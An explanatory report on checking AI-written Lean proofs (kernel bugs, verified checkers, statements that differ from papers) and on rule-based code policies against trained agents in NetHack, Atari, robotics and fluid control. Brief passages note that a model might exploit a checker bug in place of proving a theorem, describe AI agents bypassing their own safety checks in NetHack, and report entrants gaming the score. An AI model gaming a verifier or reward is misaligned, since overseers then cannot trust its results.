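Here is a small Lean proof that if it is raining and cold, then it is cold and raining:

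```
theorem swap (rain cold : Prop) : rain ∧ cold → cold ∧ rain :=
  fun ⟨r, c⟩ => ⟨c, r⟩
```

The first line states the theorem, with ∧ for "and" and → for "implies". The second line is the proof. Lean treats a proof of an implication as a function that turns any proof of the first part into a proof of the second. Slightly simplified, the check goes like this:

1. The theorem is an implication and the proof is a function, so the two forms match.
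2. The function's input is a proof of "rain and cold". It consists of r, a proof of "rain", and c, a proof of "cold".
3. The output has to prove "cold and rain", so its first part must prove "cold" and its second part "rain".
4. The first part is c and the second is r. Both match, and the kernel accepts the proof.

If the second line ended in ⟨r, c⟩, the kernel would find a proof of "rain" where it needed one of "cold", and would reject the line. It applies the same check whoever or whatever wrote the line. *Lean (proof assistant)* shows that a built-in command called grind can prove this kind of theorem automatically. The same kernel checks the resulting proof.

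### When the checker is wrong

A fault in the kernel can let a false theorem through. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The kernel had failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Three days after Kumar published, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after his report.

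Nanoda had also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug. Its developers had fixed the bug a week earlier, but Kumar had used an older copy. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on Machine Logic, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson takes the episode as evidence against this whole design. He prefers systems that protect a small set of inference rules inside the program and don't store complete proofs. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted.

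Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These results show that two independently written programs tend to have different faults. But because the mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, the results don't show how often a second checker catches errors in ordinary use.

Another approach is to prove that the checker is sound. Lean now comes with con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. It has a proof that everything it accepts is consistent, provided that ordinary set theory is. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists what must still be trusted: the official kernel, which checked that proof, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To guard against compiler faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche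 into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Con-leche checks Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library in about 100 seconds.

### Millions of lines that nobody has to read

In autumn 2026 this division of labour reached some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anthropic's agents wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that attempts to process the proof ran out of memory until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A 7,000-line checker can thus verify a proof almost 1,900 times as long.

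In November, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians rushed to check the proof and turned to con-leche, which he had just finished.

Large language models produced these proofs, whereas in olympiad geometry random guesses could replace the network. Bugs in the kernel matter more when such proofs are too long to read, because exploiting a bug might be easier for a model than proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an AI agent do this without being asked.

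### What a theorem really states

Even a perfect kernel could not check whether a formal statement matches what its users meant to prove. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that leaves the theorem true but weaker is harder to notice. If someone restricted a, b and c to positive numbers but typed n > 3 instead of n ≥ 3, Lean would accept a correct proof of a theorem that leaves out cubes.

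A person therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. For Fermat's Last Theorem that takes a minute, since the definitions of numbers and powers are in Lean's library, which experts have checked. Other theorems take much more work. The company Axiom had AI agents produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, nearly as many lines as a whole checker. In November the Xena author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, because a wrong entry in the list would probably have made the theorem false. The Hodge conjecture, which is still open, takes over 10,000 lines to state.

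Lean offers some protection against proofs in which the statement has been secretly changed. Its reference manual recommends that a person write the statement in a trusted setting. A tool called comparator then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. It also limits which axioms the proof can use, since otherwise an author could assume the theorem as an axiom. The example settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index, allow three standard axioms. Comparator doesn't check whether the person wrote the right statement.

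A correct Lean theorem may not be the one a paper announces. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of 290 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. In December it released a Lean proof that a four-dimensional space can have the topology of a sphere but not be smoothly equivalent to the ordinary sphere, which disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that Lean checked one such space, while the accompanying papers cover infinitely many.

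A written proof and its Lean version can also reach the same conclusion by different arguments. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. They found that the Lean proof does not follow the written argument. Lean's approval therefore establishes the formal theorem but does not verify the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always translate mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve in general.

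Errors of this kind are common even in small collections. After reading the Xena post, the website Artificial Wasteland audited the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Its write-up, *The Footprint Moved*, reports that six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

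## NetHack: a hand-written bot against trained agents

NetHack is a computer game from 1987 set in a dungeon drawn in text characters. A program receives a chess position or a geometry problem in full, but most of a NetHack dungeon stays hidden until the player explores it. The player has to fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, about 50 levels down, carry it back to the top and offer it to a god, which players call ascending.

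Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* why few people win the game. NetHack generates a new dungeon every time, so nobody can memorise a route. It has hundreds of types of monster and object, which interact in ways the game doesn't explain, and even good players rely on guides. When a character dies, the player starts again at the top of a different dungeon. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

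### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

The Challenge was a contest between trained agents and hand-written programs, with prizes for both. It had 483 entrants, and each finalist's program played 4,096 test games. The characters ranged from strong fighters such as the Valkyrie to the nearly helpless Tourist, so a program that could play only one of them would do badly. The organisers ranked entries by number of wins and then by median score, which decided the result because nobody won a game.

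Hand-written bots took the first three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track. That entry, RAPH, also used hand-written rules for eating, exploring and equipment, and switched to a network trained by reinforcement learning when a monster came near.

*NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports that hand-written bots outscored purely neural agents by a factor of more than four. This is compatible with the earlier figure because the two compare the bots with different agents. The earlier figure implies a median of roughly 1,800 for RAPH, and the new one implies less than about 1,300 for agents without hand-written rules. Adding rules to a network therefore seems to have helped, although the entries differed in many other ways.

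Hambro and colleagues think the bots won mainly because their programmers could write down long-term plans, such as finding Minetown. A network has to discover such a plan by trial and error, and the reward may come thousands of keystrokes later. More computing power did not make up for this. The runner-up in the neural track, Kakao Brain, trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps, using 16 graphics processors in total.

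### Inside AutoAscend

AutoAscend has no learned weights. The screen shows one level at a time, so part of the program stores what AutoAscend has seen of the others, including where the stairs lead, what lies in each pile of items and how old each corpse is. It also narrows down what an unidentified item could be, for example from its asking price in a shop.

The other part chooses what to do. The team wrote strategies that each handle one kind of task and may run for many steps. Piterbarg and colleagues count eleven main ones. A more urgent strategy can interrupt the current one, so combat interrupts exploration when a monster appears, and emergency healing interrupts combat when the character is badly hurt.

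In combat, the program scores 34 actions with a hand-written formula and takes the one with the highest score. It can move, strike, shoot or throw something, or zap a wand, each in eight directions. It can also wait, or write "Elbereth" on the floor, which scares many monsters away.

Suppose a Valkyrie is exploring and finds a floating eye one square to the east. Floating eyes hardly move, but anyone who strikes one at close quarters risks paralysis, and other monsters can then kill her while she is helpless. A decision might go like this:

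1. The program reads the screen and recognises the floating eye. Combat interrupts exploration.
2. The program scores the 34 actions. AutoAscend avoids striking floating eyes, so a blow to the east might score −100, waiting 0 and throwing a dagger east 15 (these numbers are invented). It chooses the throw.
3. "Throw east" becomes three keystrokes: t for throw, the letter of the dagger in the Valkyrie's pack, and the key for east.
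4. The program reads the screen again. If the eye is dead and no other monster is near, combat ends. The corpse is fresh and safe, so the Valkyrie eats it unless she is full, and then exploration resumes.

The last step follows the first of three food rules:

```
if there is a fresh, safe corpse and the character isn't full:
    eat it
otherwise, if the character is hungry and has a food ration:
    eat the ration
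otherwise, if the character is fainting from hunger
        and last prayed at least 500 turns ago:
    pray
```

Prayer is a last resort because the gods punish characters who pray too often. Anyone can read these rules in a minute, and an experienced player might question the third. Prayer already works when a character is "weak" from hunger, the stage before fainting. AutoAscend's characters fainted from hunger in 93% of its Challenge games, and 32% of the games ended while the character was unconscious from hunger. Praying earlier might have saved some of these characters, and a programmer could try it by changing one condition.

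Auditing the whole program would take much longer. According to Hambro and colleagues, the hand-written entries often ran to many thousands of lines. AutoAscend includes damage formulas from NetHack's own code, a solver for the game's box-pushing puzzles and a routine for characters who fall into a bank vault. An auditor would also have to work out which strategies can interrupt which others, much as a reader of XCON had to know when a specific rule overrode a general one.

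### Networks trained on AutoAscend's games

AutoAscend can play unlimited games, which makes it a convenient source of training data. Piterbarg and colleagues modified it to record its current strategy with every keystroke and collected about 110,000 games containing 3.2 billion steps. They trained networks to predict AutoAscend's next keystroke from the screen, then improved some of them with reinforcement learning. Each network trained for 48 hours on one graphics processor and played 1,024 new games.

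| Player | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic network, copying keystrokes | 658 | 403 |
| The same, also predicting the strategy | 931 | 614 |
| Network with a transformer, copying keystrokes | 1,318 | 914 |
| Basic network predicting the strategy, plus reinforcement learning | 1,551 | 972 |
| AutoAscend | 8,556 | 4,918 |

Training the basic network to also predict the strategy raised its mean score by about 40%. Enlarging the part of the network that chooses keystrokes did not help, so the gain came from the strategy labels rather than the extra weights. The best network's mean score was still less than a fifth of AutoAscend's.

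More data and larger networks did not close the gap. As the number of training games rose from 10 to 100,000, the mean score levelled off at about 1,000. A network with 99 million weights did worse than one with 51 million.

These networks were small and trained only briefly, so a much larger one might still catch up. The task was also harder than copying the ACAS Xu table, which neural networks could do closely because each entry depended on only seven quantities. AutoAscend's next keystroke may depend on something it saw on another level an hour earlier, but the networks received only the screen and had to learn what to remember.

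### A language model that writes its own tools

In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues tried a different way of learning from experience, one that never changes the model's weights. A language model plays ten games, studies the records and revises a collection of Python programs, instructions and notes, which it then uses to play ten new games. In October 2026, they reported results for six models, each playing 41 sets of ten games.

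Claude Opus 5.5 improved the most. Its mean score rose from 2,019 over the first three sets to 5,831 over the last five. After ten revisions it had 2,713 lines of tool code, and 97% of its commands ran one of those tools. The other models gained little or got worse. After ten revisions, Claude Opus 5 had written three times as much code as Opus 5.5, but it averaged 1,919 in the same ten games where Opus 5.5 averaged 9,015.

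One of Opus 5.5's tools resembles AutoAscend's prayer rule. It prays only if the character is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed recently. AutoAscend cannot skip its rule, but Opus 5.5 can bypass the tool by sending keystrokes directly to the game. It did this in an early game, and the character died while praying. The model then added an instruction to pray only through the tool. In a later game it waited until the tool allowed a prayer, with 8 of 94 hit points left, and the prayer healed the character completely. The model still sometimes bypassed the check in later games and died.

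That freedom can also be useful. In another game, the screen showed an open door with the same character as a wall. GPT-5.6 Sol's route-planning program treated the door as impassable, and the model concluded that the level had no way out. It finished with 119 points. Opus 5.5's program got stuck at the same door, but the model used one of the game's own commands to travel past it and scored 15,718. A hand-written bot with this fault would have stayed in the room unless its programmer had foreseen the problem.

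Opus 5.5's 5,831 is not directly comparable with AutoAscend's 5,300, because the first is a mean and the second is a median. A few very good games can raise a mean a lot. In the set with a mean of 9,015, three of the ten games accounted for 69% of the points. AutoAscend's mean was 8,166 in the games Piterbarg and colleagues collected and 10,105 in an earlier collection of similar size.

Opus 5.5 always played a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the easiest characters, and had an expert's guide to the game, while AutoAscend played every role. AutoAscend was probably the stronger player, since it had a higher mean with a harder mix of characters. But Opus 5.5's last five sets amount to only 50 games, each limited to two hours and 50,000 actions. Running AutoAscend on the same Valkyrie games under the same limits would show which is stronger. A full comparison would also include development costs, such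 as the $1,073 spent on model use in Opus 5.5's first 11 rounds.

### The same method in chess

Singh and colleagues also had eight models play chess against a weakened version of Stockfish. Counting a draw as half a win, Claude Fable 5's score in held-out games rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, averaged over the last five of 20 revisions. Claude Opus 5 went from 25.0% to 66.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from almost nothing to 36.9%. Gains were generally smaller against a stronger Stockfish setting.

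Much of the improvement came with chess engines that the models wrote themselves. At first, GPT-5.6 Sol chose its moves directly and lost pieces to simple attacks. Later, its notes included an instruction to start its engine immediately without inspecting it. In one game after 18 revisions, the engine chose every move and won by checkmate on move 42. The language model did little more than launch the engine, so this was close to a code policy. NetHack has no equally short set of rules for an engine to search, and in that game the models kept making decisions throughout.

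The models' chess programs also had faults that a reader could find. GPT-5.5 kept adding rules against a particular bad capture, but its program kept making it because the program played from a list of prepared opening moves before running any of the rules.

### Problems with the score and the interface

NetHack awards points for killing monsters, and new ones keep appearing on every level. A program can gain points by staying near the top of the dungeon, where the monsters are weak, without getting any closer to winning. Hambro and colleagues found that some entrants had deliberately kept their agents there. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, a critique from 2026, adds that expert players often avoid killing monsters, because a more experienced character meets more dangerous ones. It proposes counting how many new squares a player sees. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*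 measures progress by dungeon level or experience level, whichever indicates more.

Ranking by depth would still put AutoAscend ahead of the trained networks. In tests by Piterbarg and colleagues, it reached level 3.1 on average, while none of the networks averaged more than 1.4. But its lead would look much less impressive, since level 3 is still near the top of a dungeon with about 50 levels.

*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* also argues that the usual interface handicaps trained agents. Many networks cannot see the contents of a menu, or even whether one is open, so a key meant to move the character may select a menu item instead. To throw a dagger, a network must also learn to match a letter in the game's prompt with an item in the pack. AutoAscend's programmers wrote code to read this text.

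Part of the gap therefore comes from the interface rather than from weak planning, though this is probably not the main part. With all of the critique's proposed improvements in place, a trained agent saw only modestly more of the dungeon. Kakao Brain had already given its networks a list of usable items and separate choices of action, direction and item, and it still finished behind RAPH.

### Programs that have won

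No entrant in the Challenge came close to winning. A winning game scores at least 12,200, and human winners average 6.98 million. AutoAscend did better with strong characters, and one in 20 of its Valkyries scored over 30,000, but even they were far from the Amulet.

A hand-written bot, krajj7's *BotHack*, had nevertheless won an older version of NetHack. According to its development log, it first won in October 2014, but only in the game's debug mode and with extremely powerful equipment. Its first ordinary win came on 25 January 2015, after krajj7 added a tactic called pudding farming. NetHackWiki's *Bot* page lists the January win as the first by any bot.

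A black pudding is a monster that splits in two when hit with an iron weapon. A patient player could breed and kill puddings indefinitely, collecting the items they left behind and sacrificing their corpses to win favours from a god. NetHack's developers later removed these rewards. BotHack therefore shows that a program without learned weights could win the game as it then was, but not that the same program could win today. Modified versions won twice more in June 2015. The log doesn't include the number of losses, so we can infer little about the bot's reliability from these wins.

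Hand-written bots need maintenance whenever the game changes. AutoAscend's team wrote the bot for NetHack 3.6.6, and by June 2026 the game's website was distributing version 5.0.0.

GPT-6 Astra won NetHack 3.6.7 on 21 September 2026, the first recorded win by a language model (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). It won on its third attempt, again as a dwarven Valkyrie. Astra wrote all the code that connected it to the game, including helper programs for tedious tasks, and it could consult NetHack's source code. Kenny didn't read the code Astra wrote. Astra also made decisions during play, so the win doesn't show that the code could have won without the model.

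In November, the software-testing company Antithesis reported much more regular success using search. According to *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026), the company's system finds a winning sequence of moves within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons. The system explores many possible continuations of the same game, whereas AutoAscend and Astra could not undo their moves.

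## Atari games and simulated robots played by code from a coding agent

In the experiments Jiayi Weng published in May 2026, a language model wrote the programs but took no part in play, whereas GPT-6 Astra was still making decisions during its winning game of NetHack. Weng maintains EnvPool, a library of games and simulated robots for training AI agents, and wanted to check that its games worked. Running a neural network for every check took too many resources, so he had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write players in ordinary Python. Codex was using GPT-5.4.

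He first asked Codex for a strategy that solves the game Breakout, and it wrote a mediocre program. He then asked it to work in a cycle: play full games, log every score, watch videos of the failures, revise the program, simplify it and test it again. He calls this process heuristic learning in *Learning Beyond Gradients*. It resembles reinforcement learning, except that the agent edits rules instead of adjusting weights. Other researchers also use the term, for instance in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), which applies it to a programming competition at Tsinghua University.

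### Breakout, from 99 points to 864

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Clearing the first wall brings the score to 432, and clearing the second brings it to the maximum of 864.

Codex first found the ball and paddle by their colours, then worked out which of the console's 128 bytes of memory held their positions. With those numbers, the program can calculate where the ball will land:

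steps left = height of ball above paddle / downward speed

landing point = ball's position + sideways speed × steps left

Suppose the ball is 90 pixels above the paddle and 120 pixels from the left edge of the screen, moving 3 pixels down and 2 to the right at each step. Without a wall, it would reach the paddle's height in 30 steps, at 120 + 2 × 30 = 180. If the right-hand wall is at 152, the ball bounces off it and travels the remaining 28 pixels back to the left, so the paddle should go to 124.

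The first version scored 99 and the next scored 387. The log's only note on the change is "no tunnel offset", which apparently means that Codex had been shifting the paddle to dig a tunnel through the bricks and then removed the shift.

At 387 points the paddle was returning the ball reliably, but the ball had settled into a repeating path that hit no more bricks. Weng thinks a person might have kept improving the paddle's accuracy. Codex found the loop in the video and added a rule to break it. After 1,024 steps without a point, the program moves its target 12 pixels to one side, then 12 to the other, then 6 each way, changing every 256 steps. In the example, the paddle might go to 136 instead of 124, so the ball would bounce off a different part of it. The rule raised the score to 507.

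Next, the program aimed too far ahead of fast balls that had already dropped very low, and the paddle drifted away. Codex reduced the lead from six steps to three, or from 24 pixels to 12 for a ball moving 4 pixels sideways per step. The score rose to 839.

By then the loop-breaking rule was causing misses, because it pulled the paddle away from the ball when only a few bricks were left. Codex made this shift shrink over the ball's last eight steps, so that a 12-pixel shift becomes 3 pixels when the ball is two steps away. It also added a 2-pixel correction for the delay in the paddle's movement. The new version scored 864 in all three test games.

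Codex later replaced the memory readings with positions taken from the screen, and this version reached a score of 864 after seven games. Weng warns against describing this as learning Breakout in seven games, because Codex had already worked out the strategy.

A reader can follow each of these rules in a minute or two, though the constants came from trial and error, much like the values in Stockfish's old evaluation. Such programs can also be short. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025), a Breakout program revised by a language model scored 353 with 125 lines. But people gave that program the position and speed of every object, wrote its starter code and suggested strategies.

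### A robot that looks ahead

Ant is a simulated robot with four legs and eight motorised joints, and its task is to run forwards. Codex started with a rhythmic gait in which the target angle of each joint rises and falls in a wave, with the left and right legs half a cycle apart. The program pushes each joint towards its target. This gait averaged a score of about 2,290 over five runs. Steering corrections and a more complicated wave raised the score to 3,162, but a broad search for better settings did not reliably improve it.

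Codex then added the look-ahead described in the opening section, which tests corrections to the gait in a simulator. The first version scored about 3,640. After more tuning, the program averaged 6,006 over five runs, which Weng says is in the range of common reinforcement-learning results.

An auditor has to count the simulator, a physics engine called MuJoCo, and the file that describes the robot's body. Without them, the readable gait gets about half the score. The test was also easy for look-ahead, because the program made its predictions with MuJoCo, which also simulated the robot. On a real robot, the predictions would be less accurate.

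Look-ahead also makes it harder to say how little practice the program needed. Codex's log lists a total of 106,300 steps. For every real step, one version tested 48 corrections of eight steps each, which is 384 simulated steps, or 384,000 in a run of 1,000 real steps. That is more than the logged total, so the log must leave out simulated steps.

### The full set of Atari games

Weng next ran Codex without supervision on a standard set of 57 Atari games. Codex made six attempts at each game, 342 in total. Three of the six used the screen and three used the console's memory. The instructions ruled out training a neural network or reading a game's source code, and limited each attempt to 20 million frames of play.

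Atari scores differ enormously in scale, so researchers convert them to human-normalised scores:

(program's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches the human tester. In Breakout, the human got about 30 points and random play about 2, so 864 points gives a score of roughly 30. Using the median over all 57 games keeps a few results like this from dominating.

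The comparison was with two versions of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement-learning method.

| Player | Median at about 1 million steps | Median at about 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's programs, using the screen | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Codex's programs, using memory | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines version | lower than both | 0.88 |
| PPO, CleanRL version | lower than both | 0.92 |

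The programs improved faster at first, but PPO overtook them. The programs did relatively well in Asterix, Centipede, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis. PPO was much stronger in Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner.

Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer crosses rooms full of traps, needed a different kind of program. One attempt scored 400 points with a fixed list of 86 macro-actions, each a short series of moves. The program plays the list from start to finish and essentially ignores what is on the screen. It is easy to read, but it shows only a route that worked once. Weng presents it as a failure of ordinary if–then rules and says it should not count as a general way to play the game.

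### How far to trust the Atari result

The settings made such a route possible. Many Atari tests use "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the player's last action at random, so a memorised route soon fails. Weng turned this off. He also let the programs choose a new action on every frame, whereas trained agents normally choose one every four. The programs may therefore have had finer control, and a "step" may not mean the same thing for them as for trained agents.

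Choosing the best results afterwards makes a big difference too. With the better input chosen for each game, Codex's median is 0.83, against 0.80 and 0.98 for the two versions of PPO. Counting only the best run in each game raises it to 1.18. Codex can sometimes do that well, but someone using the method once would usually do worse.

The step counts also leave out the computing power Codex used to read logs, watch videos and write code. And PPO starts with random weights, while GPT-5.4's training data presumably included a great deal about Atari games.

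Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, acknowledge the same problem with their own comparison. About 200 calls to GPT-4o produced a 59-line program for landing a simulated spacecraft. It succeeded in 70% of landings, compared with 60% for PPO, but its average score was lower (144 against 214). They point out that simulated steps are cheap and that the language model is the main expense. This task didn't require a language model, because the simulator comes with a hand-written controller that scores 257 on average in the tests in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026).

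Weng also doubts that such programs could handle ImageNet, although Codex did write one that finds monsters and supplies by their colours in a version of the shooting game Doom. Some evidence for his doubt comes from language models that write a network's weights directly, without training it. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), networks written by Claude Opus 5.5 classified only 21–28% of small colour photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote a network to recognise handwritten digits. It did worse than comparing each image with the average image of each digit, which gets 82% right. These were networks rather than rules, but the results suggest that even a strong model struggles to specify in advance what objects look like in pixels. Weng would leave perception to small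 neural networks and use code for rules, safety limits and recovery from mistakes.

### Whether agents make rules affordable

Weng argues more broadly that people gave up on rule-based programs because they took too much work to maintain, and XCON's record supports him. He compares coding agents to the spinning machines of the Industrial Revolution, since thread had always been useful but took too much labour to spin by hand.

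An agent can write a test for each skill the program already has and run all the tests after every change. It can also keep videos of old failures and notes on ideas that didn't work. When a neural network learns something new, training may overwrite an older skill without anyone noticing. Weng accepts that programs can also "forget" a skill if no test covers it, so he wants agents to simplify programs as well as add to them. In the Atari runs, Codex had to simplify its program after every new best score and check that the score did not drop.

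Coding agents could plausibly make programs easier to maintain, but Weng's experiments barely test this because Breakout's rules never changed. XCON's developers, by contrast, had to update it for years to handle new computers. Easier maintenance could also make auditing harder, because an agent can rewrite a program faster than a person can reread it.

### Controlling fluids

A better test of adapting a program to new conditions came in July 2026. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) used Weng's approach to control simulated fluids with jets, heaters and moving walls. They gave the coding agents the same number of simulator steps as the reinforcement-learning methods. They also banned looking ahead in a copy of the simulator, which rules out a program like the one for Ant.

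The best program beat the best of three reinforcement-learning methods on eight of the 13 tasks, matched it on two and lost on three. In a turbulent channel, the best program reduced drag by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the best trained network. Codex cost about $12 per task on average.

Some of the programs are tiny. One calms the water in a tank by moving the cart underneath it. At each step, it measures the size of the main wave and calculates

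push = −20 × (wave now − wave one step ago), limited to between −1 and 1

action = 0.4 × previous action + 0.6 × push

If the wave grows from 0.10 to 0.13, the push is −0.6. With a previous action of −0.2, the new action is −0.08 − 0.36 = −0.44. The cart pushes against the growing wave, and the first term keeps the cart from jerking.

Another program steadies a film of liquid with five jets. Its sensors are upstream, so it waits 11 steps for a ripple to arrive before acting. When Garnier and colleagues increased the number of jets to ten, the coding agent kept the formula and changed four numbers, including the delay, which fell to 8. After about 500 practice runs, the new version beat the best trained network. An auditor who had understood the first program would have needed to check only those four changes.

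Other programs are less satisfying to read. Two follow fixed schedules without using sensor readings, like the route through Montezuma's Revenge. One of them mixes a fluid by switching between two actions every 42 steps. A third multiplies its sensor readings by a "learned vector", a list of fitted weights, so it still contains learned weights, though its formula is simple.

### Program search without a language model

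All these programs needed a language model to write them. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether that was necessary. The paper introduced a small programming language for characters in 14 simple games, with commands such as "go to" and sensors such as the distance to the nearest obstacle in a given direction. A search procedure then generated every program up to a certain size and tried each one in the game. To save time, it skipped redundant forms such as "not not A", which is equivalent to "A".

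Codex, now using GPT-5.5, wrote programs in the same language. In a third method, Codex wrote the outline of a program with one part missing, and the search tried every short expression that could fill the gap. Each method had 20 minutes per game.

| Method | Average score (search = 1) | Programs tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 0.76 | 539 |
| Search alone, on a laptop | 1.00 | 1,990,000 |
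| Codex and search together | 1.23 | 171,000 |

In one game, a mouse presses a button to make cheese appear and then has to collect it. The search found that the mouse should keep pressing until there is plenty of cheese before collecting it. Codex missed this strategy, and when the researchers later asked why, its answers usually cited a narrow view of the task and too little exploration.

The combined method also scored higher than PPO in ten of the 14 games and tied in one, although PPO trained on 100 million frames per game. But PPO had the higher average because of enormous leads in two games. In one of these, it pressed a button faster than the programs' small language allowed. The programs' scores appear to come from the same random levels that the search used to select them, which would favour a method that tries two million candidates.

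Search alone used no learned weights at any stage, but it relied on people who knew which commands and sensors would be useful. They also kept the language very small. Its only numerical constant was 2.5, so a program written in it could not have used Breakout's 12-pixel shift or the 11-step delay for the liquid film.

### Robot code without ready-made commands

In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such ready-made parts contribute. They had 12 language models write programs for robot arms in seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes and inserting a peg. In the easier versions, the models could use commands that people had written for large parts of a task. In the harder versions, the models had to combine basic tools, such as one that finds an object in a picture and one that calculates the joint angles for reaching a point.

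The models' programs failed more often as Fu and colleagues removed the ready-made commands. A short robot program may therefore succeed largely because of a library that someone else wrote, and an auditor would have to read that library too.

Robotics programmers using only the basic tools wrote scripts that succeeded 88.5% of the time. No model matched them on its first try, but the programmers could test and correct their scripts beforehand. Fu and colleagues also gave the models feedback during the task, a library of nine functions drawn from earlier successful programs, and several drafts to combine. The resulting system equalled or beat the human scripts on four of the seven tasks. Language models were still writing code while the robot worked, so the system was not a code policy.

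Even the human scripts relied on neural networks to find objects. Gao, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) that these programs are fragile partly because they accept the vision tools' output without checking it, so errors accumulate over a long task. If each of ten steps works 95% of the time and nothing corrects a failure, the task succeeds about 60% of the time.

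## Code policies against reinforcement learning on shared benchmarks

Weng had barred Codex from reading the Atari games' source code. Six months later, in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave Codex the code that defines each environment's rules, physics and rewards. They asked Codex, now running GPT-6 Astra, to write a player in Python. The finished players ran without a language model.

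The 16 tasks came from four collections that researchers often use to compare reinforcement-learning methods. In small StarCraft battles, every unit runs its own copy of the program and sees only what is nearby. In the MiniGrid tasks, a character explores rooms and sees a 7-by-7 block of squares at a time. The Box2D tasks are landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. In the particle tasks, dots cooperate by spreading out or sending each other messages.

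Codex worked on each collection in three separate sessions. It could play up to 1,600 games per task and submitted the version with the best score over 100 games. The programs received the same observations as the neural networks they competed with. Some of these networks used model-free methods, which learn only which actions lead to reward. Others used model-based methods, which also learn to predict what happens next and use the predictions for practice or planning. The networks trained for about 2 million steps in the battles and 10 million in the other tasks.

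The table shows win rates for the battles, success rates for MiniGrid and points for Box2D.

| Task | Model-free network | Program written without source code | Program written with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 Marines against 9 Marines | 95% | 79% | 85% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | 6% | 93% | 100% |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 0% | 94% | 99% |
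| Finding a key and opening a door | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Crossing four rooms | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoiding moving obstacles | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Remembering an object | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| Landing | 228 | 291 | 290 |
| Landing in wind | 148 | 281 | 278 |
| Walking | 209 | 236 | 296 |
| Walking over obstacles | −96 | −28 | −13 |

The programs also beat the model-free networks on all four particle tasks, for a total of 15 wins in 16 tasks. They lost only the battle between Marines, to QMIX, a method for training teams. The model-based networks beat the programs on more tasks. One won the Marine battle, another won a particle task, and DreamerV3 did better on both walking tasks.

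The method that scored higher did not always perform well. Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker* documentation sets the threshold for solving either walking task at 300 points. The programs and the model-free network both failed badly on the obstacle course.

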